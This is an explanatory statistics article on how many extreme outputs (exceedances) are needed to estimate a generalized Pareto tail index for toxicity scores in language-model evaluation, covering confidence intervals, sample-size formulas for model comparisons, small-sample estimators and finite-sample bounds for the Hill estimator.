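# How many extreme outputs are needed to estimate a tail index in language-model evaluation

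## Tail indices, exceedances and evaluation sets

The tail index describes how fast the probability of ever larger values falls in the tail of a distribution, where observations are few. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme values such as record floods and the largest insurance claims. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models. They score how toxic or harmful a model's outputs are and focus on the worst outputs more than the typical one. An estimate of the tail index uses only the few scores above a high threshold, so the total number of outputs in an evaluation is a poor indicator of how good the estimate is.

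Take a small toxicity evaluation. An evaluator collects 2,000 prompts, has a model write one completion for each, and runs a classifier over the completions. Each completion gets a severity score, here a probability of toxicity between 0 and 1, with higher meaning worse. The evaluator then puts a threshold u at the 95th percentile of the scores, and 100 completions lie above it. Statisticians call these 100 the exceedances, and the amount by which each one clears the threshold is its excess. If N is the number of scored outputs and q the share of them below the threshold, the number of exceedances is about

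k = (1 − q)N

so that 2,000 outputs yield 100 exceedances at q = 0.95 and only 20 at q = 0.99.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran a pilot of exactly this size with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Completions in such a setup are "extreme" only relative to the other completions. On the unperturbed model, the worst tenth had an average toxicity score of about 0.02, so the 95th-percentile threshold was at most about 0.04. Most people would find nothing toxic in a completion that scored just above that threshold.

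### What a mean leaves out

Zhou observes that benchmarks of safety and quality almost always reduce to a mean. Among 2,000 scores between 0 and 1, changing one completion's score from 0.01 to 0.99 moves the mean by about 0.0005, too little to notice. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports toxicity scores for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Most generations scored near zero, and 4.2% scored above 0.5. In a set of 2,000, that would be 84 completions. If those 84 scored 0.5 and the rest scored zero, the mean would be 0.021, the same as if every completion scored 0.021 and none was toxic.

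When scores have no upper limit, a few observations can dominate the mean. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, describe 393 insurance claims that a multinational oil company made over 15 years. The largest claim accounted for 26% of the total and the ten largest for 55%. The average claim was about 7.6 in the units of the data, and the largest was 776, roughly a hundred times as much. Removing the largest claim lowers the average by about a quarter, so the average describes neither the ordinary claims nor the ones that could hurt the insurer.

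Rare outputs matter because language models are used so heavily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at a million queries a day, a harmful output with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day on average. They also found queries for which a harmful response appeared only after thousands of samples. An evaluation with one completion per prompt will mostly miss such outputs. It can capture moderately bad outputs, and evaluators can extrapolate from those to the very bad ones as far as the statistics justify.

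### The limit theorem and the generalized Pareto distribution

Such an extrapolation needs some reason to believe that the region beyond the data resembles the region just inside it. *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (Balkema and de Haan, 1974) and *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) provide one. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold, suitably rescaled, approach a single family of curves as the threshold rises towards the top of the distribution's range. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), and the result holds whatever the distribution looks like lower down. Smith and Weissman credit Pickands with the general result and Balkema and de Haan with the part that covers tails whose limiting GPD has no upper bound. Pickands writes that his condition "holds for all common continuous distribution functions".

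An earlier report gives the intuition. de Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, considers a light bulb that has already burned for t hours and looks at how much longer it will last. The remaining life is an excess over the threshold t. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, an old bulb has the same prospects as a new one, and the threshold makes no difference. For other distributions age does matter. But if the remaining life settles into some limiting shape G at great age, then ageing the bulb further can only stretch that shape and cannot alter it. De Haan turns this into an equation,

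1 − G(x + y + cxy) = (1 − G(x))(1 − G(y)),

where c is a constant. With c = 0 the only solutions are exponential curves, and with c above zero they are power laws. A negative c cannot occur for his bulbs, because he assumes that lifetimes have no upper limit. Drop that assumption and a third kind of tail appears, one that stops at a finite point.

The GPD puts all of these into one formula with two parameters, a scale σ (always positive) and a shape ξ. The shape ξ is the tail index. For an excess above y,

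P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0,

P(excess > y) = e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

The second line is the limit of the first as ξ goes to zero. When ξ is negative, the bracket in the first line reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ, and the probability is zero beyond that point. Some papers use γ for ξ, and others use "tail index" for α = 1/ξ, which is smaller for heavier tails.

The formula implies that if the excesses over u follow a GPD with parameters σ and ξ, then the excesses over a higher threshold u + v also follow a GPD, with scale σ + ξv and the same shape ξ. Because the shape does not depend on the threshold, a model's scores can be described by a single tail index, and a fit at the 95th percentile might be informative about the 99.99th.

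The sign of ξ determines the type of tail. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, also called a heavy or long tail. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, or approximately exponential above a high enough threshold, as with the normal distribution. A negative ξ means the distribution has a finite upper limit. The table applies the formula to one value of ξ for each type, assuming a severity score whose scale has no upper limit, such as the log-odds of a toxicity probability.

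| Probability that an excess is above | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 2σ | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 5σ | 0 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 10σ | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.028 |

The tail types differ widely in how often an excess reaches 10σ. With ξ = −0.2, none can, because the tail ends at 5σ. With ξ = 0, about one exceedance in 22,000 does, and with ξ = 0.5, one in 36 does.

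Different values of ξ are harder to tell apart near the threshold than far above it. Out of 100 exceedances, the expected number with an excess above σ is 33, 37 or 44, depending on ξ, and chance alone shifts such counts by about five either way. Most of the evidence about shape therefore comes from the few largest scores. Even with ξ = 0.5, a sample of 100 exceedances contains only about three excesses above 10σ on average, and about 6% of such samples contain none.

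### Size and shape

A simpler way to look beyond the mean is to average only the bad outputs. Tail value-at-risk (TVaR) is the mean score among the outputs above a given quantile, so at the 0.9 quantile it is the average of the worst tenth. Zhou takes the statistic from Nitsure and colleagues (2024), who proposed ranking language models by it, and points out that it measures the size of a tail but not its shape.

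Under a GPD, the mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. TVaR at the quantile of the threshold u is u plus the mean excess, so many combinations of σ and ξ give the same TVaR. Suppose two models have the same threshold, one with ξ = 0 and σ = 1 and the other with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. Both have a mean excess of 1, so their TVaR is identical, but the excess is above 10 in about one in 22,000 exceedances from the first model and one in 121 from the second. The case for estimating ξ is that it would reveal such a difference between real models when TVaR would not. How often real models differ in this way is an empirical question.

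### Fitting the tail

The standard method is called peaks over threshold. Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2018), in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, describe the usual practice of treating the limit theorem as exact above some finite threshold. The steps for an evaluation set are as follows.

1. Score every output.
2. Choose a threshold u. A common rule is to take the lowest one above which the estimates stop drifting.
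3. Drop every score at or below u and subtract u from the others. This leaves k excesses, y₁ to yₖ.
4. Find the σ and ξ under which those excesses are most probable. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, and they maximise −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).
5. Report the estimate of ξ together with an interval.

A computer does the maximising quickly. Smith and Weissman note that once the ratio τ = ξ/σ is fixed, the best ξ is the average of log(1 + τyᵢ) over the k excesses, so the search is over τ alone instead of both ξ and σ.

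The usual 95% confidence interval for the tail index extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, with the standard error calculated from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. This assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is a large-sample result. Smith and Weissman warn that, in a closely related model for annual maxima, this approximation improves slowly as the sample grows. Zhou instead resamples the data many times, refits the model each time, and takes the middle 95% of the estimates (a bootstrap interval). Neither method can correct for a threshold at which the GPD fits badly.

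### What "reliable" can mean

The number of exceedances needed depends on what the estimate is for, and people who ask for a reliable tail index may want any of three things.

Evaluators may want a narrow interval around ξ for one model, perhaps because they intend to extrapolate from it. This is hard with 100 exceedances. One fit in Zhou's pilot had an interval from 0.235 to 1.004. A GPD has a finite variance at the bottom of that range but not even a finite mean at the top.

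Or they may only want the sign of ξ, to know whether the scores have a power-law tail or an upper limit. This can take very little data when ξ is far from zero. Smith and Weissman refit a record of 92 annual maximum floods at Hartford, Connecticut, and get ξ = −0.26 with a standard error of 0.06. Annual maxima are fitted with a different distribution from the GPD, but ξ has the same meaning in both. The interval runs from about −0.37 to −0.14, so the sign looks settled even though the estimate is imprecise. If the true ξ had been −0.02, a sample of that size would have had almost no chance of settling the sign.

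Evaluators usually want to know whether one model has a heavier tail than another, or whether a change in training made the tail heavier. This comparison needs more data than estimating a single model's tail index to the same precision, because both estimates have sampling error. If the estimates are independent and equally precise, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either one, so matching the precision of a single estimate takes twice as many exceedances from each model. The difference between the two indices may also be much smaller than either index's distance from zero, which would make it harder to detect.

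In all three uses, the sampling error depends on k, not on N. In the 2,000-prompt example, 1,900 scores help set the threshold but don't enter the likelihood. A set of 10,000 prompts with a threshold at the 99th percentile also leaves 100 exceedances, so its estimate of ξ is about as noisy as the one from 2,000 prompts with a threshold at the 95th. The variance of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, provided the exceedances are independent. In *Adaptive tail index estimation*, Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025) call k the "extreme sample size" to distinguish it from the total.

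The larger set does have an advantage, though, because only a larger N allows both a high threshold and many exceedances. The limit theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises without end, and at any threshold an evaluator can actually use, the excesses follow a GPD only approximately. The resulting error is threshold bias, and collecting more outputs at the same quantile level does not remove it. Reducing this bias can increase sampling error, since, as Lederer and colleagues note, too small a k brings high variance and too large a k may bring bias. Papastathopoulos and Tawn give the example of a trial that tested four doses of a drug for liver toxicity on 606 patients. If the dose groups were equal in size, a threshold at the 95th percentile would leave seven or eight patients per dose, too few to fit anything. A threshold low enough to keep fifty per dose would include the top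 third of each group, where there is little reason to expect a GPD.

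## The number of exceedances that sampling error requires

Suppose for now that the excesses follow a GPD exactly, so that there is no threshold bias and all the error comes from chance. Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, worked out how maximum-likelihood estimates of a tail behave in large samples. When ξ is above −1/2, the estimate of ξ varies around the true value in an approximately normal way, with a standard error of about

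(1 + ξ)/√k.

Neither N nor the scale σ appears in the formula. With 100 exceedances, the standard error is 0.08 at ξ = −0.2, 0.10 at ξ = 0 and 0.15 at ξ = 0.5, so heavy tails are harder to measure than light ones. Halving the error takes four times as many exceedances.

Zhou's 2,000-prompt pilot offers a rough check of the formula. The fit with a bootstrap interval from 0.235 to 1.004 gave an estimate of 0.686 from 100 exceedances. With those values, the formula gives a standard error of 0.17 and an interval from 0.36 to 1.02. The bootstrap interval is about a sixth wider and extends lower, but the formula gets the size of the error roughly right.

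### Where the formula comes from

If the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, values of σ and ξ slightly away from the best ones fit the data noticeably worse, and the estimate is precise. If the peak is flat, a wide range of values fits almost equally well. Fisher information measures how sharp the peak should be on average. It is the expected second derivative of the negative log-likelihood for one observation. With two parameters it has three distinct terms, which Smith and Weissman give for the GPD:

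- for σ alone, 1/(σ²(1 + 2ξ))
- for ξ alone, 2/((1 + ξ)(1 + 2ξ))
- for σ and ξ jointly, 1/(σ(1 + ξ)(1 + 2ξ))

These terms form a two-by-two matrix, and its inverse divided by k contains the approximate variances of the estimates. The determinant of the matrix is 1/(σ²(1 + ξ)²(1 + 2ξ)). The variance of the ξ estimate is the σ term divided by this determinant and by k. Everything cancels except

(1 + ξ)²/k,

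and the square root of that is Smith's standard error.

The inverse also shows that the errors in the two parameters are linked. At ξ = 0 the correlation between the two estimates is about −0.71, so a sample that makes the scale look too large tends to make the shape look too small. This link is expensive. If an evaluator somehow knew σ in advance, the variance at ξ = 0 would be 1/(2k) instead of 1/k, and half as many exceedances would give the same precision. (The Hill estimator, which works only for positive ξ, has no separate scale to fit and a smaller standard error, ξ/√k.)

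Fisher information is useful for planning because it can be calculated from a guess at ξ, without any data. After collecting data, statisticians generally prefer to use the curvature of the actual likelihood at its peak, as Smith and Weissman note.

### What fails at or below −1/2

All three information terms have 1 + 2ξ in the denominator, so they grow without bound as ξ falls towards −1/2. This happens because of how excesses are distributed near the upper limit of a bounded tail, where the density is proportional to the remaining distance raised to the power −1/ξ − 1. That power is 4 at ξ = −0.2, so very few excesses come near the limit. It falls to 1 at ξ = −1/2 and to 0 at ξ = −1, where the distribution is uniform. Below −1, the density grows without bound near the limit. When many excesses lie close to the limit, the largest one locates it far more precisely than an average over k observations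 could, and the usual argument for a normal estimate with an error proportional to 1/√k no longer holds.

Chen, Ye and Zhao (2017), in *Minimum Distance Estimation for the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, report that maximum likelihood performs poorly for ξ between −1 and −1/2 and has no solution below −1, where the likelihood grows without bound as the fitted upper limit approaches the largest excess. In one of their examples, a record of wave periods off Bilbao, Spain, every estimate of ξ was below −1/2, and maximum likelihood gave no estimate at three of the five thresholds.

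Raw toxicity probabilities can cause the same problem because they cannot exceed 1. One of Zhou's fits to such scores gave ξ = −1.01, and at that value Smith's formula produces a slightly negative standard error.

### A narrow interval for one model

The half-width of a 95% interval is h = 1.96(1 + ξ)/√k. Solving for k gives

k ≥ (1.96(1 + ξ)/h)².

| True ξ | h = 0.2 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
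| −0.2 | 61 | 246 | 983 |
| 0 | 96 | 384 | 1,537 |
| 0.5 | 216 | 864 | 3,457 |

The rule depends on ξ, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. The required number of exceedances rises with ξ, so a cautious plan uses the largest value that seems plausible.

An interval of ±0.1 for the tail index ξ can leave the probability of rare outputs very uncertain. Suppose the estimate is 0 and the scale σ is known. At ξ = 0.1, about one exceedance in 1,000 has an excess above 10σ. At ξ = 0, the proportion is about one in 22,000, and at ξ = −0.1 it is zero because the tail ends at 10σ. Four times as many exceedances would narrow the interval to ±0.05, but the probability would still range from about one in a million to one in 3,300. An interval of ±0.1 is probably narrow enough to describe the tail in general terms, but it is too wide for extrapolating as far as 10σ.

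### Settling the sign

An evaluator who wants to know whether the tail is heavier than exponential can test the hypothesis that ξ = 0. Under that hypothesis the standard error is 1/√k, so the test rejects zero when the estimate is more than 1.96/√k away from it. If the true index is some positive ξ, the estimates centre on ξ with a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k, and 80% of them lie above ξ − 0.84(1 + ξ)/√k. For the test to have 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the departure from zero), that point has to lie at or above the rejection line:

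√k ≥ (1.96 + 0.84(1 + ξ))/ξ.

For ξ = 0.2 this gives about 220 exceedances, and for ξ = 0.1 about 830. Detecting a bounded tail takes slightly fewer because its standard error is smaller, with about 170 needed for ξ = −0.2 and 740 for ξ = −0.1. By the formula, 42 would be enough at ξ = 0.5, but the formula is doubtful in samples that small. Near zero the required number grows roughly as 1/ξ², and no sample size can establish that ξ is exactly zero.

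The sign of the tail index can also be uncertain even when the estimate is several standard errors from zero. Smith and Weissman fit 37 annual maximum temperatures from Kelowna, British Columbia, from 1984 to 2020. The estimate was −0.42 with a standard error of 0.10, which implied that temperatures could not exceed 39.8 °C. On 30 June 2021, Kelowna recorded 44.6 °C. When Smith and Weissman let the distribution shift with the region's average summer temperature, the estimate moved to −0.21 with a standard error of 0.15, and the 95% interval included zero. The standard error in the first fit covered only chance variation under a model with the same distribution every year, not the possibility that the model was wrong.

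### Comparing two models

Now take two language models with k exceedances each and roughly the same ξ. For independent estimates, the standard error of the difference is (1 + ξ)√(2/k). A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of 1.96 such standard errors. For 80% power the true difference Δξ has to be larger again by 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. Zhou writes the resulting bound as

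k ≥ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²(1 + ξ)²/Δξ²,

where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% test and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. With ξ = 0 the bound is about 15.7/Δξ². Each model then needs 393 exceedances to detect a difference of 0.2, 1,570 for 0.1, 3,204 for 0.07 and 6,280 for 0.05.

These figures are somewhat too low, for two reasons. First, they use the standard error for ξ = 0 for both models, although one of them must have a different index. With each model's own standard error, comparing ξ = 0 with ξ = 0.1 takes about 1,730 exceedances per model, and comparing 0 with 0.2 takes about 480. Second, both tails may be heavy, which requires a larger correction. The four estimates in Zhou's pilot were between 0.69 and 0.97. If both models had the standard error for ξ = 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 5,100 exceedances per model.

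The two models need not have equal numbers of exceedances. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/k₁ + 1/k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the two models' numbers of exceedances, so a large baseline run can partly make up for a small run of the second model. With 10,000 exceedances for the baseline, the second model needs about 850 to detect a difference of 0.1, instead of the 1,570 each model needs when the numbers are equal. The second model needs at least about 785, however large the baseline is.

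A small comparison is likely to miss a real difference and tends to exaggerate any difference it finds. With 100 exceedances per model and ξ near zero, the observed difference has to reach 0.28 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.1, that happens about 11% of the time. Every significant result in the right direction is then at least 2.8 times the true difference, and a few significant results point the wrong way.

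### The cost of stricter rules

Evaluators often compare two models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap, which is much stricter than the ordinary two-sample test. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its estimate, so two equally wide intervals separate only when the estimates differ by 3.92 single-model standard errors. The ordinary test requires a difference of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. Requiring non-overlap therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.77 in the two-sample bound, which raises the constant from 15.7 to 2(2.77 + 0.84)², or about 26. This lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6% but requires two thirds more exceedances.

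Zhou's protocol requires non-overlap and an estimated difference above 0.10, so Zhou describes the two-sample bound as necessary but not sufficient. When the true difference is exactly 0.10, about half of the estimates fall below that threshold however large the sample is, and the pass rate in Zhou's simulations levels off near 46%.

Comparing several pairs of models increases the required number of exceedances further. Four models make six pairs, and six tests at the 5% level can have up to a 30% chance of at least one false positive when no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For six pairs, each test uses a 0.83% level, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.64, and the constant becomes about 24. The constant grows slowly after that, reaching about 34 for the 45 pairs among ten models. An evaluator who decides beforehand to compare three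 new models only with a baseline has three tests instead of six and a constant of about 21.

The table gives the exceedances per model for 80% power at ξ = 0.

| Rule | Constant | Δξ = 0.2 | Δξ = 0.1 | Δξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 15.7 | 393 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Six tests with Bonferroni | 24.2 | 606 | 2,420 | 9,690 |
| Two 95% intervals must not overlap | 26.1 | 653 | 2,610 | 10,400 |
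| Non-overlap of Bonferroni-widened intervals, six pairs | 41.8 | 1,050 | 4,180 | 16,700 |

The last row both widens the intervals and requires that they not overlap. Non-overlap of ordinary 95% intervals already holds each comparison to a false-positive rate of 0.6%, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.83% for six pairs. Widening the intervals as well adds very little protection and requires about 1,600 more exceedances per model at Δξ = 0.1.

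### What happens in small samples

All of this relies on large-sample theory, but an evaluation may yield only a few dozen exceedances. Hosking and Wallis simulated small samples in an influential 1987 study. In samples below 500, two simpler methods had smaller bias and overall error than maximum likelihood, according to the summary in *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model* (Ashkar and Tatsambon, 2007).

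The method of moments chooses the GPD whose mean and variance match those of the excesses. If m is the mean of the excesses and s² is their variance, the estimate of ξ is (1 − m²/s²)/2. The method of probability-weighted moments replaces the variance with a weighted average in which larger excesses count for less, so a single huge value affects the estimate less.

Hosking and Wallis also had trouble computing maximum likelihood estimates. At ξ = −0.4, their algorithm failed to converge in more than 41% of samples of size 15 and more than 14% of samples of size 25. Hydrologists, among the main users of the GPD, largely switched to the other methods. Asai (2023), in *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions*, still cites the 1987 results when listing the drawbacks of maximum likelihood.

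The failures seem to have come mostly from the algorithm. Ashkar and Tatsambon simulated 1,000 samples for each combination of nine values of ξ from −0.4 to 0.4 and four sample sizes from 15 to 100. The later algorithm they used, by Choulakian and Stephens, converged every time. A failed fit today is therefore a reason to check the software, or whether ξ is below −1/2, before blaming the sample size.

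Their simulations also showed that the simpler methods can produce impossible fits. When these methods estimate a negative ξ, the implied upper limit sometimes lies below the largest excess in the sample. With 100 exceedances and ξ = −0.4, this happened in 16% of moment fits and 22% of probability-weighted fits, no lower than with 15 exceedances. At ξ = 0 the rates were 0.2% and 1.6%. Maximum likelihood never produces such a fit.

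Ashkar and Tatsambon measured how accurately each method estimates the excess that one exceedance in 100 surpasses. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a fraction of the true value, with ML standing for maximum likelihood.

| k | ML, ξ = 0.4 | Moments, ξ = 0.4 | ML, ξ = 0 | Moments, ξ = 0 | ML, ξ = −0.4 | Moments, ξ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
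| 25 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With 15 exceedances from a heavy tail, the typical error of maximum likelihood is larger than the quantity being estimated. By 100 exceedances, the gap between maximum likelihood and moment-based estimation has narrowed. Switching from maximum likelihood to moments reduces the error about as much as adding 25% more data at ξ = 0, or about 40% more at ξ = 0.4. These gains are useful but small compared with the fourfold increase in data needed to halve the error.

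The method of moments probably does better in heavy tails because its estimates are artificially capped. Since m²/s² is always positive, the moment estimate of ξ is always below 1/2, so it cannot produce the extremely heavy-tailed fits that maximum likelihood sometimes gets from a few points. The probability-weighted estimate has a similar cap at 1. *Improving PWM Methods for the GEV Distribution* describes a 1999 objection by Coles and Dixon that the probability-weighted method, when used for the related distribution for maxima, assumes ξ is below 1. They argued that anyone with this information could add it to the likelihood as a penalty on large values of ξ.

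The ceiling could cause large errors for toxicity scores. All four of Zhou's pilot estimates were above 0.68, and the method of moments would have put all of them below 0.5. Standard errors for these methods are also valid over a narrower range. *G07BFF*, a fitting routine in the NAG numerical software library, supplies the large-sample variances only when the estimate is below 1/4 for moments and below 1/2 for probability-weighted moments.

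In 2009, Zhang and Stephens proposed estimating the ratio ξ/σ by averaging a grid of candidate values, each weighted by its likelihood, instead of picking the single best value. Zhang refined the method a year later. With 100 exceedances, the grid has 30 candidates. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to a likelihood with a flat or lopsided peak. Chen and colleagues found that Zhang's estimator works well for ξ above −1/2 but deteriorates sharply below it. Their own estimator keeps the fitted curve close to the observed distribution while limiting the influence of any one point. It does about as well as Zhang's above −1/2 and much better below.

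The number of exceedances required has the same order of magnitude with all of these estimators. For ξ above −1/2, maximum likelihood is efficient, so no regular alternative has a smaller variance in large samples. An estimator that does better with 50 exceedances makes an extra assumption or accepts some bias, and its advantage shrinks as k grows.

Confidence intervals need more data than point estimates to be reliable. Chen and colleagues tested 95% intervals from a form of bootstrap at sample sizes of 20, 50 and 100. With maximum likelihood or Zhang's estimator, the intervals covered the true value less than 95% of the time when there were fewer than 100 exceedances, or when ξ was −0.5 or −1.

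The normal approximation can give an interval that includes impossible values. For the Hartford floods, Smith and Weissman estimate an upper limit of 33.2 feet, with a 95% interval from 28.1 to 38.3. But the record contains a flood of 30 feet, so the limit cannot be lower than that. A Bayesian analysis of the same data, which uses the whole likelihood and not just the curvature at its peak, gives an interval from 30.8 to 48.6 feet.

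### Fixed minimums

The standard error falls smoothly as 1/√k, so no particular number of exceedances is a natural cutoff. Rules of thumb such as "at least 50 exceedances" or "at least 100" are convenient, and each implies a level of precision. The table shows that precision for ξ near zero, with 80% power in the last two columns.

| k | Half-width of 95% interval | Smallest positive ξ distinguishable from 0 | Smallest detectable Δξ |
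|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1,570 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Nothing in particular supports a minimum of 50 exceedances, and both the simulations of interval coverage and the first row of the table are evidence against it. There is some evidence for a minimum of 100, because that is roughly where the intervals of Chen and colleagues start to become reliable for unbounded tails. This makes 100 a reasonable floor for using the formulas at all, but an estimate from 100 exceedances is still too noisy for most comparisons between models.

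Hosking and Wallis give 500 as the sample size below which other estimators outperform maximum likelihood, which does not show whether any of them is precise enough. Zhou uses 500 for a different purpose, as the default minimum for admitting a model to a comparison, and gives no derivation for it. For a difference of 0.10, the smallest that the protocol would report, Zhou's own formula gives 1,570, about three times the default.

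## Error bounds that hold at finite sample sizes

Smith's standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k comes from a theorem about the limit as k, the number of exceedances, grows to infinity. The theorem doesn't limit how far the true error can exceed this value at a finite k, such as 100 or 500. The low coverage that Chen and colleagues found below 100 exceedances shows that this problem does occur.

A finite-sample bound is stronger than an asymptotic one because it holds for every value of k. The analyst picks a failure probability δ, say 5%, and the bound gives a margin that the error exceeds with probability at most δ. Lederer and colleagues note that finite-sample bounds are much rarer than asymptotic ones in extreme value theory. Most finite-sample bounds with explicit constants are for the Hill estimator, because statisticians know its exact distribution in one ideal case.

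### The Hill estimator and its exact distribution

Hill proposed the estimator in 1975. Take the k largest scores, X₁ to Xₖ, and let the next largest score be the threshold u. The estimate is the average log-ratio

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ log(Xᵢ/u).

If the three largest scores are 40, 20 and 10 and the next is 5, their ratios to 5 are 8, 4 and 2. The logarithms of these ratios are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, so the estimate, which is their mean, is 1.39.

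In the ideal case the tail is exactly Pareto, which means that a score above u also exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−1/ξ). Setting x = ue^t turns this into

P(log(X/u) > t) = e^(−t/ξ),

so each log-ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The threshold is itself one of the scores and varies from sample to sample, but this does no harm. Given the value of u, the k scores above it behave like k independent draws from the distribution above u. Dividing by ξ, the ratio ξ̂/ξ is then an average of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. Such an average has a Gamma distribution with shape k, mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√k.

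This argument does not require a large k. With 10 exceedances, ξ̂/ξ lies between 0.48 and 1.71 with 95% probability, whereas the normal approximation gives 0.38 to 1.62. With 100 exceedances, the exact range is 0.81 to 1.21 and the approximate range is 0.80 to 1.20. An evaluator can also get a 95% confidence interval for ξ by dividing the estimate by each end of the exact range. For an estimate of 0.5 from 100 exceedances, the interval is about 0.41 to 0.61.

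Maximum likelihood for the GPD offers no such shortcut, because its estimate has no closed formula.

### A bound with explicit constants

Real tails are only roughly Pareto, so a usable bound has to deal with bias as well as chance. Lederer and colleagues keep the two apart. For any power-law tail, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

|ξ̂ − ξ| ≤ ξV(k, δ) + B(k, N, δ).

V covers chance variation and B covers threshold bias. V is a quantile of the distance between the Gamma average and 1, which a computer can find to any accuracy, and it also satisfies

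V ≤ √(2 log(4/δ)/k) + log(4/δ)/k.

The 4 comes from splitting the failure probability δ. Half of it covers samples in which the threshold falls unusually low in the distribution, where the bias is larger. The other half covers chance errors and is split equally between estimates that are too high and too low, so each direction gets δ/4. By a standard inequality for Gamma variables, the average differs from its mean by more than √(2t/k) + t/k in a given direction with probability at most e^(−t). Setting e^(−t) = δ/4 gives the formula.

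At δ = 0.05, log(4/δ) is 4.38. If the bias is zero, a relative error of at most 20% requires √(8.76/k) + 4.38/k ≤ 0.2, which holds when k, the number of exceedances, is at least about 260. A relative error of at most 10% requires about 960 exceedances. The normal approximation for the Hill estimator gives 96 and 384 for the same two error levels.

| Exceedances for a relative error of at most | 50% | 20% | 10% |
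|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, 95% | 15 | 96 | 384 |
| Exact Gamma quantile, with half of δ set aside for bias | 21 | 130 | 500 |
| Explicit formula for V | 51 | 260 | 960 |

Setting aside half of δ increases the number of exceedances needed by about a third. The rest of the gap, roughly a factor of two, comes from using a one-line formula, which an evaluator with a computer has no reason to do.

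These figures assume the tail is exactly Pareto above the threshold. For other tails, B is positive, and the theorem gives no number for it without further assumptions. It shows only that B vanishes as k/N approaches zero.

Even a small departure from an exact Pareto distribution can make confidence intervals inaccurate. Kevei and Viharos (2024), in *Generalized Rényi statistics*, simulated samples of 5,000 from an exact Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5 and from a slightly perturbed version, in which the score exceeded with probability p is p^(−1/2)(1 + p/2) instead of p^(−1/2). For the perturbed version, 90% intervals around the Hill estimate were accurate only for small k. The cause is bias, which by calculation is about −0.024 with the top 500 scores. The standard error is 0.022, so the interval covers the true value roughly 70% of the time. With the top 1,000, the bias is about three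 times the standard error, and coverage drops below 10%.

*Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) gives an argument that, for any useful estimator, no theorem can put a single number on B that holds for every power-law tail. One can keep any distribution unchanged up to some very high level and attach a power law of any index beyond it. If one output in a million lies beyond that level, a set of 10,000 outputs has at most a 1% chance of containing even one of them. At least 99% of the time, the data are therefore the same whichever index the true tail has. A finite-sample guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how soon the tail settles into its final shape, and the sample alone cannot verify that assumption.

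### Letting the data choose k

In practice, an evaluator doesn't know how large k can be before bias dominates the error. The main contribution of Lederer and colleagues is a rule that picks k from the data without estimating the bias. The rule compares Hill estimates at different k. As long as bias is small, these estimates should differ only by chance, and V limits the size of those differences.

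1. Choose a grid K of candidate values of k. Their experiments use powers of 1.1, rounded down, which gives about 97 candidates for N = 10,000.
2. Divide the failure probability equally among the candidates, so that each gets δ/|K|, where |K| is the number of candidates. Compute V at that stricter level.
3. Discard candidates for which V is 1/2 or more.
4. Starting from the smallest remaining k, compare its estimate with the estimate at every smaller candidate j. Accept k if every difference is at most ξ̂(k)(V(j) + 3V(k))/(1 − 2V(k)).
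5. Stop at the first k that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The proof compares the chosen k with an ideal value k*, the largest candidate at which bias is still no greater than the chance term ξV. Up to k*, no estimate is off by more than 2ξV, so with probability at least 1 − δ the estimates agree well enough that the rule does not stop early. It may run past k*. But any later candidate that passes has also passed the comparison with k*, so its estimate cannot have drifted far. When V at k* is below 1/6, the resulting error is at most

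6ξV/(1 − 6V).

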